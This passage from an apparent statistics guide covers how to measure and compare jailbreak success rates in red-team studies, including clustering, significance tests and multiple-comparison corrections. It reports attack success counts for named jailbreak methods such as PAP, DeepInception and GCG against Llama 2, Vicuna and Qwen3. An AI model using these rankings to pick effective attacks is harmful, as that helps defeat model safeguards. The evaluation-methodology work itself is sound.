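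If the team made 100 attempts at each goal and saw the same pattern, the pooled interval would shrink to about 8% to 12%. But the team would have learned almost nothing new about other goals, because the first attempt at each goal would already have shown which one works.

The clustered standard error handles this case only partly. At 9.5 points its size is sensible, but adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from −9% to 29%, and a success rate can't be negative. The normal curve is no better suited to success on one goal in ten here than it was with single attempts.

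If none of the 200 attempts succeeds, the formula fails because it gives a clustered standard error of zero. Every score is zero and so is the average, so the pooled standard error and every product in the triple sum are zero too. This is when a developer would most like to know how large the true rate could be, and a standard error of zero gives no indication of that.

If the 200 failed attempts had been independent, the exact two-sided 95% upper limit on the one-shot success rate would be 1.8%. The true limit depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from 200 identical failures, but a limit of 30.8% is safe whatever the value of ρ. Zero successes on ten goals puts that limit on the any-of-20 rate, and the one-shot rate can't be higher than the any-of-20 rate. The extra attempts were still useful because they extended the 30.8% limit to an attacker who tries 20 times, while one attempt per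 goal would have limited only the one-shot rate.

### Goals that resemble one another

Repeated attempts are the most obvious kind of cluster, but different goals can also share features that make their results similar. Bowyer and colleagues observe that questions in language model tests are often correlated in highly structured ways. A red team that rewrites each of ten requests in five ways has 50 prompts, but not 50 independent goals.

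Translating a test question is much like paraphrasing a harmful goal. The MGSM test has 2,500 questions, made by putting 250 school mathematics problems into ten languages each. In Miller's analysis of results from Anthropic models, the standard error was 0.86 points when every question was treated as independent (the naive estimate) and 1.62 points when versions of the same problem were grouped together (the clustered estimate). The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

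Templates can create even stronger clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of a mathematics problem from each template. The intraclass correlation between versions of the same template was about 0.74, so ten versions gave only as much information as 1.3 independent problems. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, typically at about 0.04, so 20 of them gave as much information as about 12 independent tasks.

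Red teams often build prompts from templates too. If a team wraps all 50 goals in one jailbreak template, its results can support a claim about that template. For a claim about "role-play jailbreaks" in general, the team has only one cluster, and no formula can estimate from one template how much templates differ. Qiu tested the equivalent case with 40 programming tasks from one project. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to resample whole clusters at random, but with one project there was nothing to resample, and the resulting intervals never contained the true score. Qiu got much better results by using the correlation from earlier tests. A team that has tested other models on the same goals could do this too, although Qiu warns that the correlation is specific to a particular pairing of model and benchmark.

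Results for goals in the same harm category, such as fraud or weapons, also tend to agree, because a developer may have trained the model to refuse some topics more firmly than others. Whether the team should treat categories as clusters depends on how it chose them. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue that the need to adjust depends on the study's design and cannot be determined from the data alone. A team needs to adjust if it picks three harm categories and wants to draw conclusions about 20, because it has not seen most of the clusters, but not if it draws goals at random from all 20. Abadie and colleagues simulated a large population in 100 groups and drew people from it at random. In one sample the clustered standard error was 25 times the ordinary one, yet the ordinary one was correct because the sample included all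 100 groups.

Qiu found the same with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each simulated test used only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and 99% of the time when every test had the same mix. A red team can therefore avoid much of this problem by fixing each harm category's share of the goals in advance to match its share of the population the team wants to describe.

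Clusters can also sit inside larger clusters. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) examines 15,960 attack runs on AI agents, which come from just 266 pairs of tasks. It reports that 84.9% of the unsafe actions came from attacks carried in a service's response rather than a local file, with an interval of 80.1% to 89.4% that allows for clustering by task. Treating the 9,199 unsafe runs as independent would have given about 84.2% to 85.6%. Even the wider interval does not account for any similarity between tasks set in the same scenario.

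### These goals, or goals like them

So far, the aim has been to learn about goals that the team did not test. A team may instead want to know only how the model behaves on the goals it has. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar questions.

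For a fixed set of goals, differences in difficulty cause no sampling error, because a repeat of the study would use the same goals. The only sampling error comes from variance within each goal, and enough attempts can make that error as small as needed. In the evenly spread example, ten goals with 20 attempts at each give a standard error of 2.9 points for those ten goals and 9.6 points for the population. The pooled figure of 3.5 points matches neither. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) cites a similar result from real tests of programming ability, in which Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

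Ye also describes an extreme case in which the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score on the fixed set is then exactly 50% every time, with no sampling error. Similarly, if the model always complies on one of the ten all-or-nothing goals and never on the others, its rate on those ten goals is exactly 10%, but its rate on similar goals could be anywhere from 0.3% to 44.5%.

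A correction from survey statistics connects the two aims. If a team draws its n goals at random from a list of M, the between-goal variance in the formula is multiplied by 1 − n/M. For a team that draws 50 of HarmBench's 400 goals, this factor is 0.875. If the team tests all 400, the factor is zero and only the within-goal variance is left. If the population of goals is practically unlimited, the factor is close to one. When Qiu left this correction out, predictions of how much scores would vary were off by 13% to 35%.

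Treating the goals as a fixed set suits a developer that runs the same 50 goals before and after an update to check whether the update changed anything. It also suits a claim about a published benchmark, as long as readers don't extend the claim beyond that benchmark. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models questions as draws from a distribution of difficulty, but focuses on the number of responses because a benchmark's questions are usually fixed in practice. A team using a public benchmark can't easily add questions, but extra responses to the existing ones still don't provide evidence about other questions.

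Most headline claims about safety are about harmful goals beyond the ones tested. Whether a model refuses the particular 50 requests in a public file matters little by itself, because a developer could train it to refuse them. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, one model may clearly do better on these 50 goals, while it can be unclear which would do better on another 50.

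### Are hand-picked goals a sample of anything?

The formulas for generalizing to a wider population assume that goals are drawn from it at random, which red teams almost never do. Miller's framework explicitly assumes that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. A critic can reply that hand-picked goals are not a random sample of any population, so there is no basis for using an interval to generalize beyond them.

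Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, make this argument about research on crime. One of their examples is a study of women in a particular shelter for victims of domestic abuse. To treat these women as a random sample, a researcher has to imagine a population of all the women whom the same social forces might have brought to a shelter. Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". They would accept a description of the women in the shelter, as long as the researcher drew no inference about anyone else.

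They also show that small departures from independence matter. In a simulation, probation officers were more likely to report an offender if they had reported the previous one. The true standard error was about 50% larger than the usual formula gave. When officers instead looked back over their last four cases, it was about 60% larger, and the dependence was much harder to detect. People who write harmful requests may behave similarly. A writer who finds that one request about forged documents works may well add three more.

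Methodologists have not settled whether researchers can formally generalise from deliberately chosen samples. Sterba (2009) found that some psychology textbooks rule this out, while others allow it under certain conditions. The problem is common in AI testing too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is easiest to get.

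Brain research offers a good reply to the critic. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) discusses studies that scan volunteers' brains while they look at a few pictures. Researchers choose the pictures carefully, but they want to draw conclusions about angry faces in general, not about ten photographs. Westfall and colleagues say that items count as random if others could have served the purpose just as well, even if researchers chose them carefully. The exception is a set that covers the whole population, such as all the single-digit numbers.

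In one data set, 111 volunteers saw pictures of ten angry and ten fearful faces. The standard analysis ignored differences between faces within each group and found a difference in response 3.3 times as large as its uncertainty. When Westfall and colleagues allowed for those differences, the ratio fell to 0.7, which is not statistically significant. They also warn that with very few pictures, even an unlimited number of volunteers may not be enough to reach a significant result. In red teaming, attempts correspond to the volunteers and goals to the pictures.

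This reply makes a convincing case that the error should include differences between goals if another 50 goals would have done just as well. It does not show that the goals represent what real attackers ask for. Milletarì and Kundu call independent draws from a common population a modelling assumption and note that deliberately selected tasks may need a different model. Even when the interval is used only for other goals the same people might have written, it is too narrow if the writers kept returning to ideas that worked, and too wide if they spread their goals evenly over many topics.

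The critic's argument doesn't justify the pooled interval either. If the goals weren't sampled from any wider population, the team should report the results for those goals and drop the wider claim, because making 20 attempts at each goal doesn't make the set more representative.

A team that wants to keep the wider claim can draw its goals at random from a longer list, which makes the sampling assumption true for that list. If it writes its own goals, it can have the same people write a second batch and see how much the rate changes.

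## Comparing two cells, then a whole heatmap

Readers usually compare a success rate with the others in the table. A heatmap can have dozens of *cells*, each giving the rate for one attack on one model. The gap between two cells includes the sampling error of both, and in a large heatmap some gaps will be wide by chance alone.

### Two models on the same 50 goals

Suppose a red team makes one attempt at each of 50 goals on two models. Model A never complies, and model B complies on five goals. To test whether the gap could be luck, the team assumes that both models have the same true rate and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if its p-value is below 5%.

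*Fisher's exact test* calculates the p-value for two separate samples, as if the team had drawn 50 goals for model A and another 50 for model B. It takes the total number of successes as given, here five among 100 results. If the models are equally vulnerable, any five of the 100 results are equally likely to be the successes. The chance that all five belong to model B is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) = 2.8%.

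All five successes could just as easily have been model A's, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 5.6%. With six successes against none, it drops to 2.7%. So on 50 goals, a model with no successes differs significantly from one with six, but not from one with five.

Most red-team studies test both models, A and B, on the same goals, which makes a *paired comparison* possible. *McNemar's test* ignores every goal on which the models had the same outcome. If the models are equally vulnerable, each remaining goal is like a fair coin toss between success on A alone and success on B alone. If b goals succeed only on A and c only on B, the exact p-value is twice the chance of getting min(b, c) or fewer heads in b + c tosses, with a maximum of 1.

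Pairing the results by goal can change whether a difference between two models is statistically significant. Suppose attacks succeed on 15 of 50 goals with one model and on 23 with the other. Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.15. If all 15 goals are among the 23, the models differ on eight goals, all in the same direction, and McNemar's test gives 0.008. If the two sets share only seven goals, about what chance would produce, then eight goals succeed only with the first model and 16 only with the second, and McNemar's test gives 0.15. A reader who sees only the success rates of 30% and 46% can't tell which case applies.

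Miller shows the same thing with standard errors. For separate samples, the variance of the difference between two rates is the sum of their variances. With shared goals, it is that sum minus twice the covariance, so the difference is more precise whenever the same goals tend to be easy for both models. In Miller's example, with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance without extra responses, though Miller mistakenly gives the reduction as one third.

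Pairing does not help when one model has no successes, because then every success on the other model is a goal on which they differ. For five successes against none, the exact McNemar p-value is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.3%, and for six against none it is 3.1%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the less strict *mid-p* version for tests with 15 to 100 items. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, so five against none has a p-value of 3.1% and is significant at the 5% level. Because the choice of version can decide whether a result this close to the threshold is significant, a team should choose its test before seeing the results.

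### Why overlapping error bars do not settle it

Two cells can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. For example, 15 successes out of 50 goals have a 95% Wilson interval from 19% to 44%, and 26 out of 50 have one from 39% to 65%. The intervals overlap by about five points, yet Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04.

Two rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If both rates have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of each rate, so the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors.

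Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) avoid this problem in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* by drawing 83.4% intervals, which stop overlapping when the rates are almost exactly 2.77 standard errors apart. This works for independent rates with similar standard errors. When both models are tested on the same goals, no choice of interval width makes the overlap check reliable, because the precision of the difference depends on which goals succeeded on both models. Longjohn and colleagues prefer an interval for the difference itself.

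### Forty-five comparisons at once

Ten models form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Suppose all ten have the same true rate, so that any significant gap is a false positive. If each test had exactly a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*.

For a real table of ten models on 50 goals, 90% is too high. One reason is that exact tests on small counts rarely reach their nominal 5% false positive rate. Two models that differ on five goals or fewer can never produce a significant result in the exact McNemar test. If they differ on eight goals, only an 8–0 split is significant, and it would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. If the true false positive rate were 2% per test, 45 independent tests would still produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time.

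The tests also overlap, because each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs. If one model scores unusually well by chance, it can cause several false positives together. With large samples, this overlap alone lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 90% to about 63%, though the average number stays at 2.25.

Shared goals reduce the figure again if the team uses Fisher's test, because an easy set of goals raises every model's rate together and the gaps between models vary less than they would with separate samples. McNemar's test already accounts for the shared goals. If all the true rates are close to zero, false positives can become very rare. For rates in the middle of the range, the family-wise error rate remains many times 5%.

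### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, a p-value must be at most 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another. The stricter threshold requires a much larger difference between models. If one model has no successes on 50 goals, the difference is significant only if another has at least 11, or 22%, instead of the six that are enough for a single comparison. Ten successes give a Fisher p-value of 0.00119, which is slightly too high.

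*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls a different error, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The team again sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit, then declares the k results with the smallest p-values significant, even if some exceed their own limits. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain form of positive dependence.

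In the next table, five models are each compared with a model that had no successes on 50 goals.

| Successes | Fisher p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 0.0012 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 8 of 50 | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 |
| 7 of 50 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 |
| 6 of 50 | 0.0267 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0400 |
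| 5 of 50 | 0.0563 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Two differences are significant with the Bonferroni correction, three with Holm, and four with Benjamini-Hochberg, the same number as with no correction. Benjamini-Hochberg can be very lenient when most p-values are tiny. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to 30 headline results, all of which passed, and calls it "a weak sieve" in such a case.

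Under Holm's correction, whether a result is significant can depend on the other results in the set. *EnvOS* (2026), an audit of AI agents that operate computers, works this out in advance for its exact tests. An 8–0 split has a p-value of 0.0078, which is above the first step's limit of 0.0042. If six other tests pass first, the same split is significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.047.

Arawjo considers Bonferroni too strict for AI evaluations, because comparisons on the same items are strongly correlated. This matters more in larger grids, such as one with eight models and five prompts each, which has 40 cells and 780 pairs. Arawjo recommends either Romano and Wolf's procedure, which estimates these correlations from the data, or Shaffer's, which accounts for which hypotheses can be true together. With three models, for example, once A and B are known to differ, C can't be equal to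 both. At most one of the two remaining hypotheses of equality can then be true, so Shaffer's procedure compares the next p-value with 0.05, while Holm's uses 0.025.

None of these procedures determines which tests belong in the same family. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers the sensible rule that a family consists of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". A single comparison fixed in advance therefore needs no correction, even if the paper contains many others. The choice of family can change whether a result is significant. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) made 40 paired comparisons, 28 of them planned before the main data came in. An improvement in one Gemini model was significant after Holm correction over the planned 28, but not over all 40.

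### The luckiest of 20 attacks

A paper can mislead by picking out its best cell, even if it reports no significance tests. Suppose a team tries 20 attacks on 50 goals, and each attack has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring attack will typically succeed on nine goals, or 18%, and the lowest-scoring will often succeed on only one or two. Fisher's test for nine successes against one gives a p-value of 0.016, even though the attacks are equally good. The test is invalid here because the team chose those two cells because they were furthest apart.

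The winning attack's expected score on 50 new goals would still be 10%. Shared goals make the attacks' results rise and fall together, which would bring the luckiest attack's score closer to the others. But the highest of several noisy rates is still likely to be too high.

A team can avoid the bias by choosing the attack on one set of goals and measuring it on another. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested different configurations of each attack on about 15 development prompts, kept the ones with the highest success rates, and left those prompts out of the 264 used for the benchmark. Fifteen prompts are too few to identify the best configuration reliably, but a poor choice would only weaken the attack and would not inflate its reported success rate.

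Models can cause the same problem as goals. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude from the benchmark any model they had used to tune attacks, but they had used one of the eight tested models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, for tuning. They acknowledge that the measured effect of the attacks on that model may be too high.

### Partial pooling

Corrections make it harder to call a gap significant, but they don't change the rates, so the luckiest attack would still show 18%. *Partial pooling* does change the estimates, by moving each cell's rate towards the average. Cells with the least data move the most.

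Longjohn and colleagues do this with a hierarchical model, in which the rates themselves come from a shared distribution. Applied to attacks on a single model, their version has three levels. The number of successes for attack j on N goals follows a binomial distribution with true rate θ_j. The true rates of all the attacks come from one Beta(α, β) distribution. The values of α and β get a prior of their own, and the data show which values are plausible. Given α and β, the estimate for an attack with X successes is

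(X + α) / (N + α + β).

In effect, each attack gets α extra successes and β extra failures. If the fitted distribution is Beta(5, 45), nine successes on 50 goals become 14 on 100, so the estimate falls from 18% to 14%. An attack with 90 successes on 500 goals also starts at 18%, but its estimate falls only to 17.3%. If the attacks differ no more than chance would explain, the fitted distribution is narrow and every estimate is close to its mean, 10% in this example.

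Partial pooling seems the better approach when a team wants realistic estimates for a whole heatmap, such as how well its best attack will do next time. Unlike the corrections, it assumes that nobody had reason, before seeing the data, to expect any particular attack to stand out. If 19 attacks are variations on an old trick and one is new, the model will pull the new attack's estimate towards those of the old ones, possibly wrongly. The team can give the new attack a separate average, but it should decide to do so before seeing the results. The simple version also treats the cells' errors as independent, so if the cells share goals, the model needs an extra term for each goal's difficulty. Partial pooling also does not guarantee any particular family-wise error rate.

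The priors can also influence the result too much. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tasks, where model B was truly slightly better on one task. An interval from resampling the data included zero, so it missed the difference, while the hierarchical model found it. But their analysis had largely assumed this difference, because the priors were centred on a success rate of 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, each with the weight of about 4,000 questions.

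### The 81 rates of Nguyen and colleagues

Nguyen and colleagues published a good table for practicing these comparisons. It gives 81 success rates, covering eight attacks and a baseline of plain requests on three models, as scored by three judges. Every rate uses the same 50 goals. They claim no statistical significance for any difference, partly because they ran the complete experiment only once. They also recommend keeping the outcome of each request so that others can make paired comparisons, but their table gives only totals. For most pairs of cells, readers therefore have to use Fisher's test, which is likely to be too cautious if the same goals tend to succeed in both cells.

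The 81 cells form 3,240 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction for all of them, a significant difference would require 16 successes against none. Most of those pairs are uninteresting because they differ in attack, model and judge all at once. It is more useful to test which attacks work better than plain requests on the same model, which takes 24 comparisons for a single judge. The next table shows the successes out of 50 according to one of the judges, a Qwen3-30B model that follows StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. A tick means the attack's success rate differs significantly from the rate for plain requests after Holm correction.

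| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| PAP | 11 ✓ | 50 ✓ | 18 ✓ |
| DeepInception | 15 ✓ | 16 | 25 ✓ |
| AutoDAN | 0 | 32 ✓ | 23 ✓ |
| GCG | 9 ✓ | 17 | 14 ✓ |
| Rewriting | 0 | 32 ✓ | 2 |
| PAIR | 4 | 17 | 10 ✓ |
| In-context attack | 0 | 22 | 1 |
| Low-resource languages | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Without correction, 12 of the 24 differences are significant. Ten of them survive Bonferroni, 11 survive Holm, and all 12 survive Benjamini-Hochberg. The one that survives only Benjamini-Hochberg is the low-resource-language attack on Vicuna, which did worse than plain requests, with three successes against 12. GCG on Llama 2 survives Holm but not Bonferroni, and its survival under Holm depends on the choice of test. Its Fisher p-value of 0.0026 is below Holm's limit of 0.0036 at that step, but the exact McNemar p-value for nine successes against none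 is 0.0039, above the limit.

The size of a difference between two success rates is a poor guide to whether it is statistically significant. On Vicuna, the in-context attack raised the success rate from 24% to 44%, but this rise is not significant even before correction (p = 0.057). On Llama 2, PAP produced a similar rise, from 0% to 22%, which remains significant after every correction because rates vary less near zero.

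The table supports few claims about which attack is best. PAP has the highest average across the three models, at 52.7%, followed by DeepInception at 37.3%. PAP's lead comes entirely from Vicuna, where it succeeded on all 50 goals and the next-best attacks succeeded on 32. That gap would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 3,240 pairs. DeepInception is ahead of PAP by 15 goals to 11 on Llama 2 and by 25 to 18 on Qwen3, but neither gap is significant even without the correction.

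Nguyen and colleagues also found that two attacks swapped rank on Vicuna when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. Rewriting initially led DeepInception by 32 successes to 16, but after the change it trailed by 8 to 33. The first gap has a p-value of 0.0025, and the second has a p-value below one in a million. When corrected for all 28 pairs of attacks in that column, the first gap passes the Holm correction but fails Bonferroni. Testing only whether the order reversed takes just two comparisons, and both gaps pass easily. The reversal looks real for goals like these, although repeating the whole experiment could still give different rates.

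Plain requests succeeded on 12 goals with Vicuna and on none with either of the other models. This difference (p = 0.0002) remains significant after correction for all 27 comparisons between models under this judge. But many of Vicuna's other differences from these models depend on the attack. DeepInception, for instance, did almost equally well on Vicuna and Llama 2.

Some of the largest gaps are between judges. On Vicuna, the low-resource-language attack succeeded on all 50 goals according to a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but on three according to the Qwen3 judge. The judges disagreed on 47 goals, always in the same direction, which is too many to attribute to chance under any correction for the size of this table. The two judges therefore measure different things, but this comparison doesn't show which one is right.

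### Whether to correct an exploratory heatmap

Some red-team studies correct for multiple comparisons across cells. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how much guardrails, filters placed in front of a model, contribute to its refusals. They made 54 comparisons with the exact McNemar test, and 24 remained significant after Holm correction. The stars in their tables mark uncorrected p-values so that readers can apply a different correction. They note that Holm correction accounts only for chance variation at the prompt level, and that a repeat could still give different results because of the model's randomness or a change by its provider.

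Other studies correct for multiple comparisons within small groups of tests. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applies Holm to three comparisons at a time, within one model and one experiment, and acknowledges that this is more lenient than correcting over all of its roughly thirty tests. To be significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.017 in a group of three, but below 0.0017 in a group of thirty. Wan and colleagues also use Holm, and one apparent gap between two models is no longer significant after the correction.

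A correction can't support a claim that two cells are the same, because it makes every difference harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues report as a result that one guardrail showed no significant difference between harmful requests in text and in images. The raw counts are better evidence, since it blocked 99 of 100 requests in each form. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which is not a red-team study, seven of 16 cells were significant before Holm correction and six after. The one that dropped out was a control in which no effect was expected, but the paper still warns that a non-significant result does not show that a cell has no effect.

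Many teams make no correction. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, make none across 30 cells in a test of jailbreak defences, and say the bold type in their table is purely descriptive. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, decline to correct because their study is exploratory. They tested seven models against five families of attack, with 50 prompts in each cell, and showed the results as a heatmap.

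There is a good case for leaving p-values uncorrected when looking for vulnerabilities. A team loses little by following up a false lead, whereas a missed weakness may end up in a released model, and corrections make such misses much more common. Suppose one model has had no successes on 50 goals and another has a true success rate of 15%. The second model has a 78% chance of reaching the six successes needed for significance in a single comparison, but only a 12% chance of reaching the 11 needed after a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs. A team that wants a list of cells to test again should probably leave its p-values uncorrected, or control the false discovery rate, and then retest those cells with fresh goals.

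The argument is weaker once the paper ranks models or reports significant differences. Niloy and Rahaman found significant differences for 14 of the 21 pairs of models, based on 250 prompts per model. A standard test on their published totals gives the same 14, of which nine remain significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction and 13 after Benjamini-Hochberg. Mistral-7B's differences from the other six models all remain significant, so the conclusion that it is the most vulnerable of the seven does not depend on the correction, but the order of the other six is much less certain.

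The Holm correction can account for the 21 reported comparisons, but not for other definitions of success that a team might have chosen had the results been different. Niloy and Rahaman openly state that they decided to count partly harmful answers as successes after seeing the judge's results. That rule gave an overall success rate of 29.1%, while counting only fully harmful answers would have given 2.6%.

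## Simulated evaluations: which intervals keep their promise

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. Nobody can check this directly on a real model, because its true rate is unknown, but a larger run on the same model is a partial substitute. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used five attempts at each of 30 mathematics problems to estimate, for each of 20 models, the share of problems the model would solve at least once in 60 attempts. The 95% intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average, and all 20 contained the figure calculated from 80 attempts per problem. But those 80 attempts were at the same 30 problems, so the check could not detect errors from the choice of problems.

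A simulation avoids the problem, because the statistician sets the true rate and can count how often the intervals contain it.

### Coverage for a single rate

Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations of this kind for tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 data sets at each rate, for a total of 80,000 data sets across the four sizes. They repeated everything with five random seeds, and coverage barely changed.

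With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives much lower coverage for smaller tests, about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. When true rates are spread evenly, every possible number of successes is equally likely, so half of all three-question tests have zero or three successes and produce an interval of zero width.

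The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to 95% at every sample size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of the first two.

The main experiment is weak evidence for the Bayesian interval. If the simulated rates come from the same distribution as the prior, a 95% Bayesian interval must have an average coverage of exactly 95%, however few questions there are, so the experiment could only confirm that the code works. The experiments in the appendix are more informative, because there the true rates cluster around 17%, 50% or 83% while the analysis still assumes a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation.

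### Clusters and comparisons

In the simulation of clustered questions, each group of questions has its own success rate, which varies around the model's overall rate. The strength of the clustering is also random, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6. Red-team results can be similarly clustered, and the correlation is about 0.5 in the invented study with ten attempts at each of 50 goals. In small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage at every test size, and its coverage stayed close to the target when the true rates did not match its prior.

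For two models tested on separate questions, the normal-approximation interval for the difference again fell far short of its stated coverage in small tests. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test could instead be too wide. They describe the odds ratio, which is the odds of success on one model divided by the odds on the other, and they were infinitely wide in 43.5% of simulations with three questions and still in 1.9% with 100.

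Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian alternative. The analyst draws a few thousand plausible true rates for each model from its updated distribution and subtracts one set from the other. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval, and the share above zero is the probability that the first model has the higher rate. In the earlier example, attacks succeeded on none of 50 goals with model A and on five with model B. With uniform priors, the probability that B is more vulnerable is 98.7%, whereas Fisher's two-sided p-value was 5.6%, which is not significant. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extremely pessimistic priors, which helps explain why the test is conservative.

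The simulations of two models tested on the same questions used results that were usually positively correlated. All the non-Bayesian methods tested had low coverage in small tests. The paired normal approximation did about as well as the Bayesian method when the two models had equal true rates, but did worse as the difference between the rates grew.

### The case for the normal approximation

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem as the default, but assumes "a large number of questions". The tests used as examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions.

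The best argument for this approach is that the same basic formula works for partial credit, clusters and paired comparisons. If two developers each publish a rate and a standard error, a reader can compare their models from those figures alone. The Wilson interval is designed for independent successes and failures. For clustered results, Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method that would do better than the clustered standard error.

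Accounting for clusters can also matter more than the choice of interval. In the invented study, even a Wilson interval is far too narrow if it treats all 500 attempts as independent. It runs from 5.9% to 10.7%, while the clustered normal approximation gives about 2% to 14%.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold. They argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and they deliberately avoid naming a threshold. Their alternatives take a few lines of code and do no worse on large tests, so an analyst can always use them without having to decide whether a test is large enough for the normal approximation.

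For a single rate with one attempt per goal, the Wilson interval is clearly the right choice, because it takes no extra work. The choice is harder with repeated attempts. The Bayesian model needs an assumption about how success rates vary between goals. If every attempt fails, the results contain almost no information about how strong the clustering is, so the prior largely determines the interval. With dozens of goals and plenty of successes, Miller's clustered standard error is a reasonable choice.

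### Simulations for fewer than 100 items

Arawjo tested a wider range of methods, mainly on samples of 15 to 100 items. The simulated pass rates were 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 98%, with 2,000 data sets for each combination of rate and sample size. More than half of these rates are within ten points of 0% or 100%, so they resemble red-team results more closely than evenly spread rates would. The table shows the results for a single rate.

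| Method | Average coverage | With 15 items | With 50 items | Worst setting | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 69.1% | 87.5% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 23.0 |
| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 81.0% | 20.9 |

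The worst setting was probably ten items with a true rate of 2% or 98%. At 2%, all ten items fail about 82% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width.

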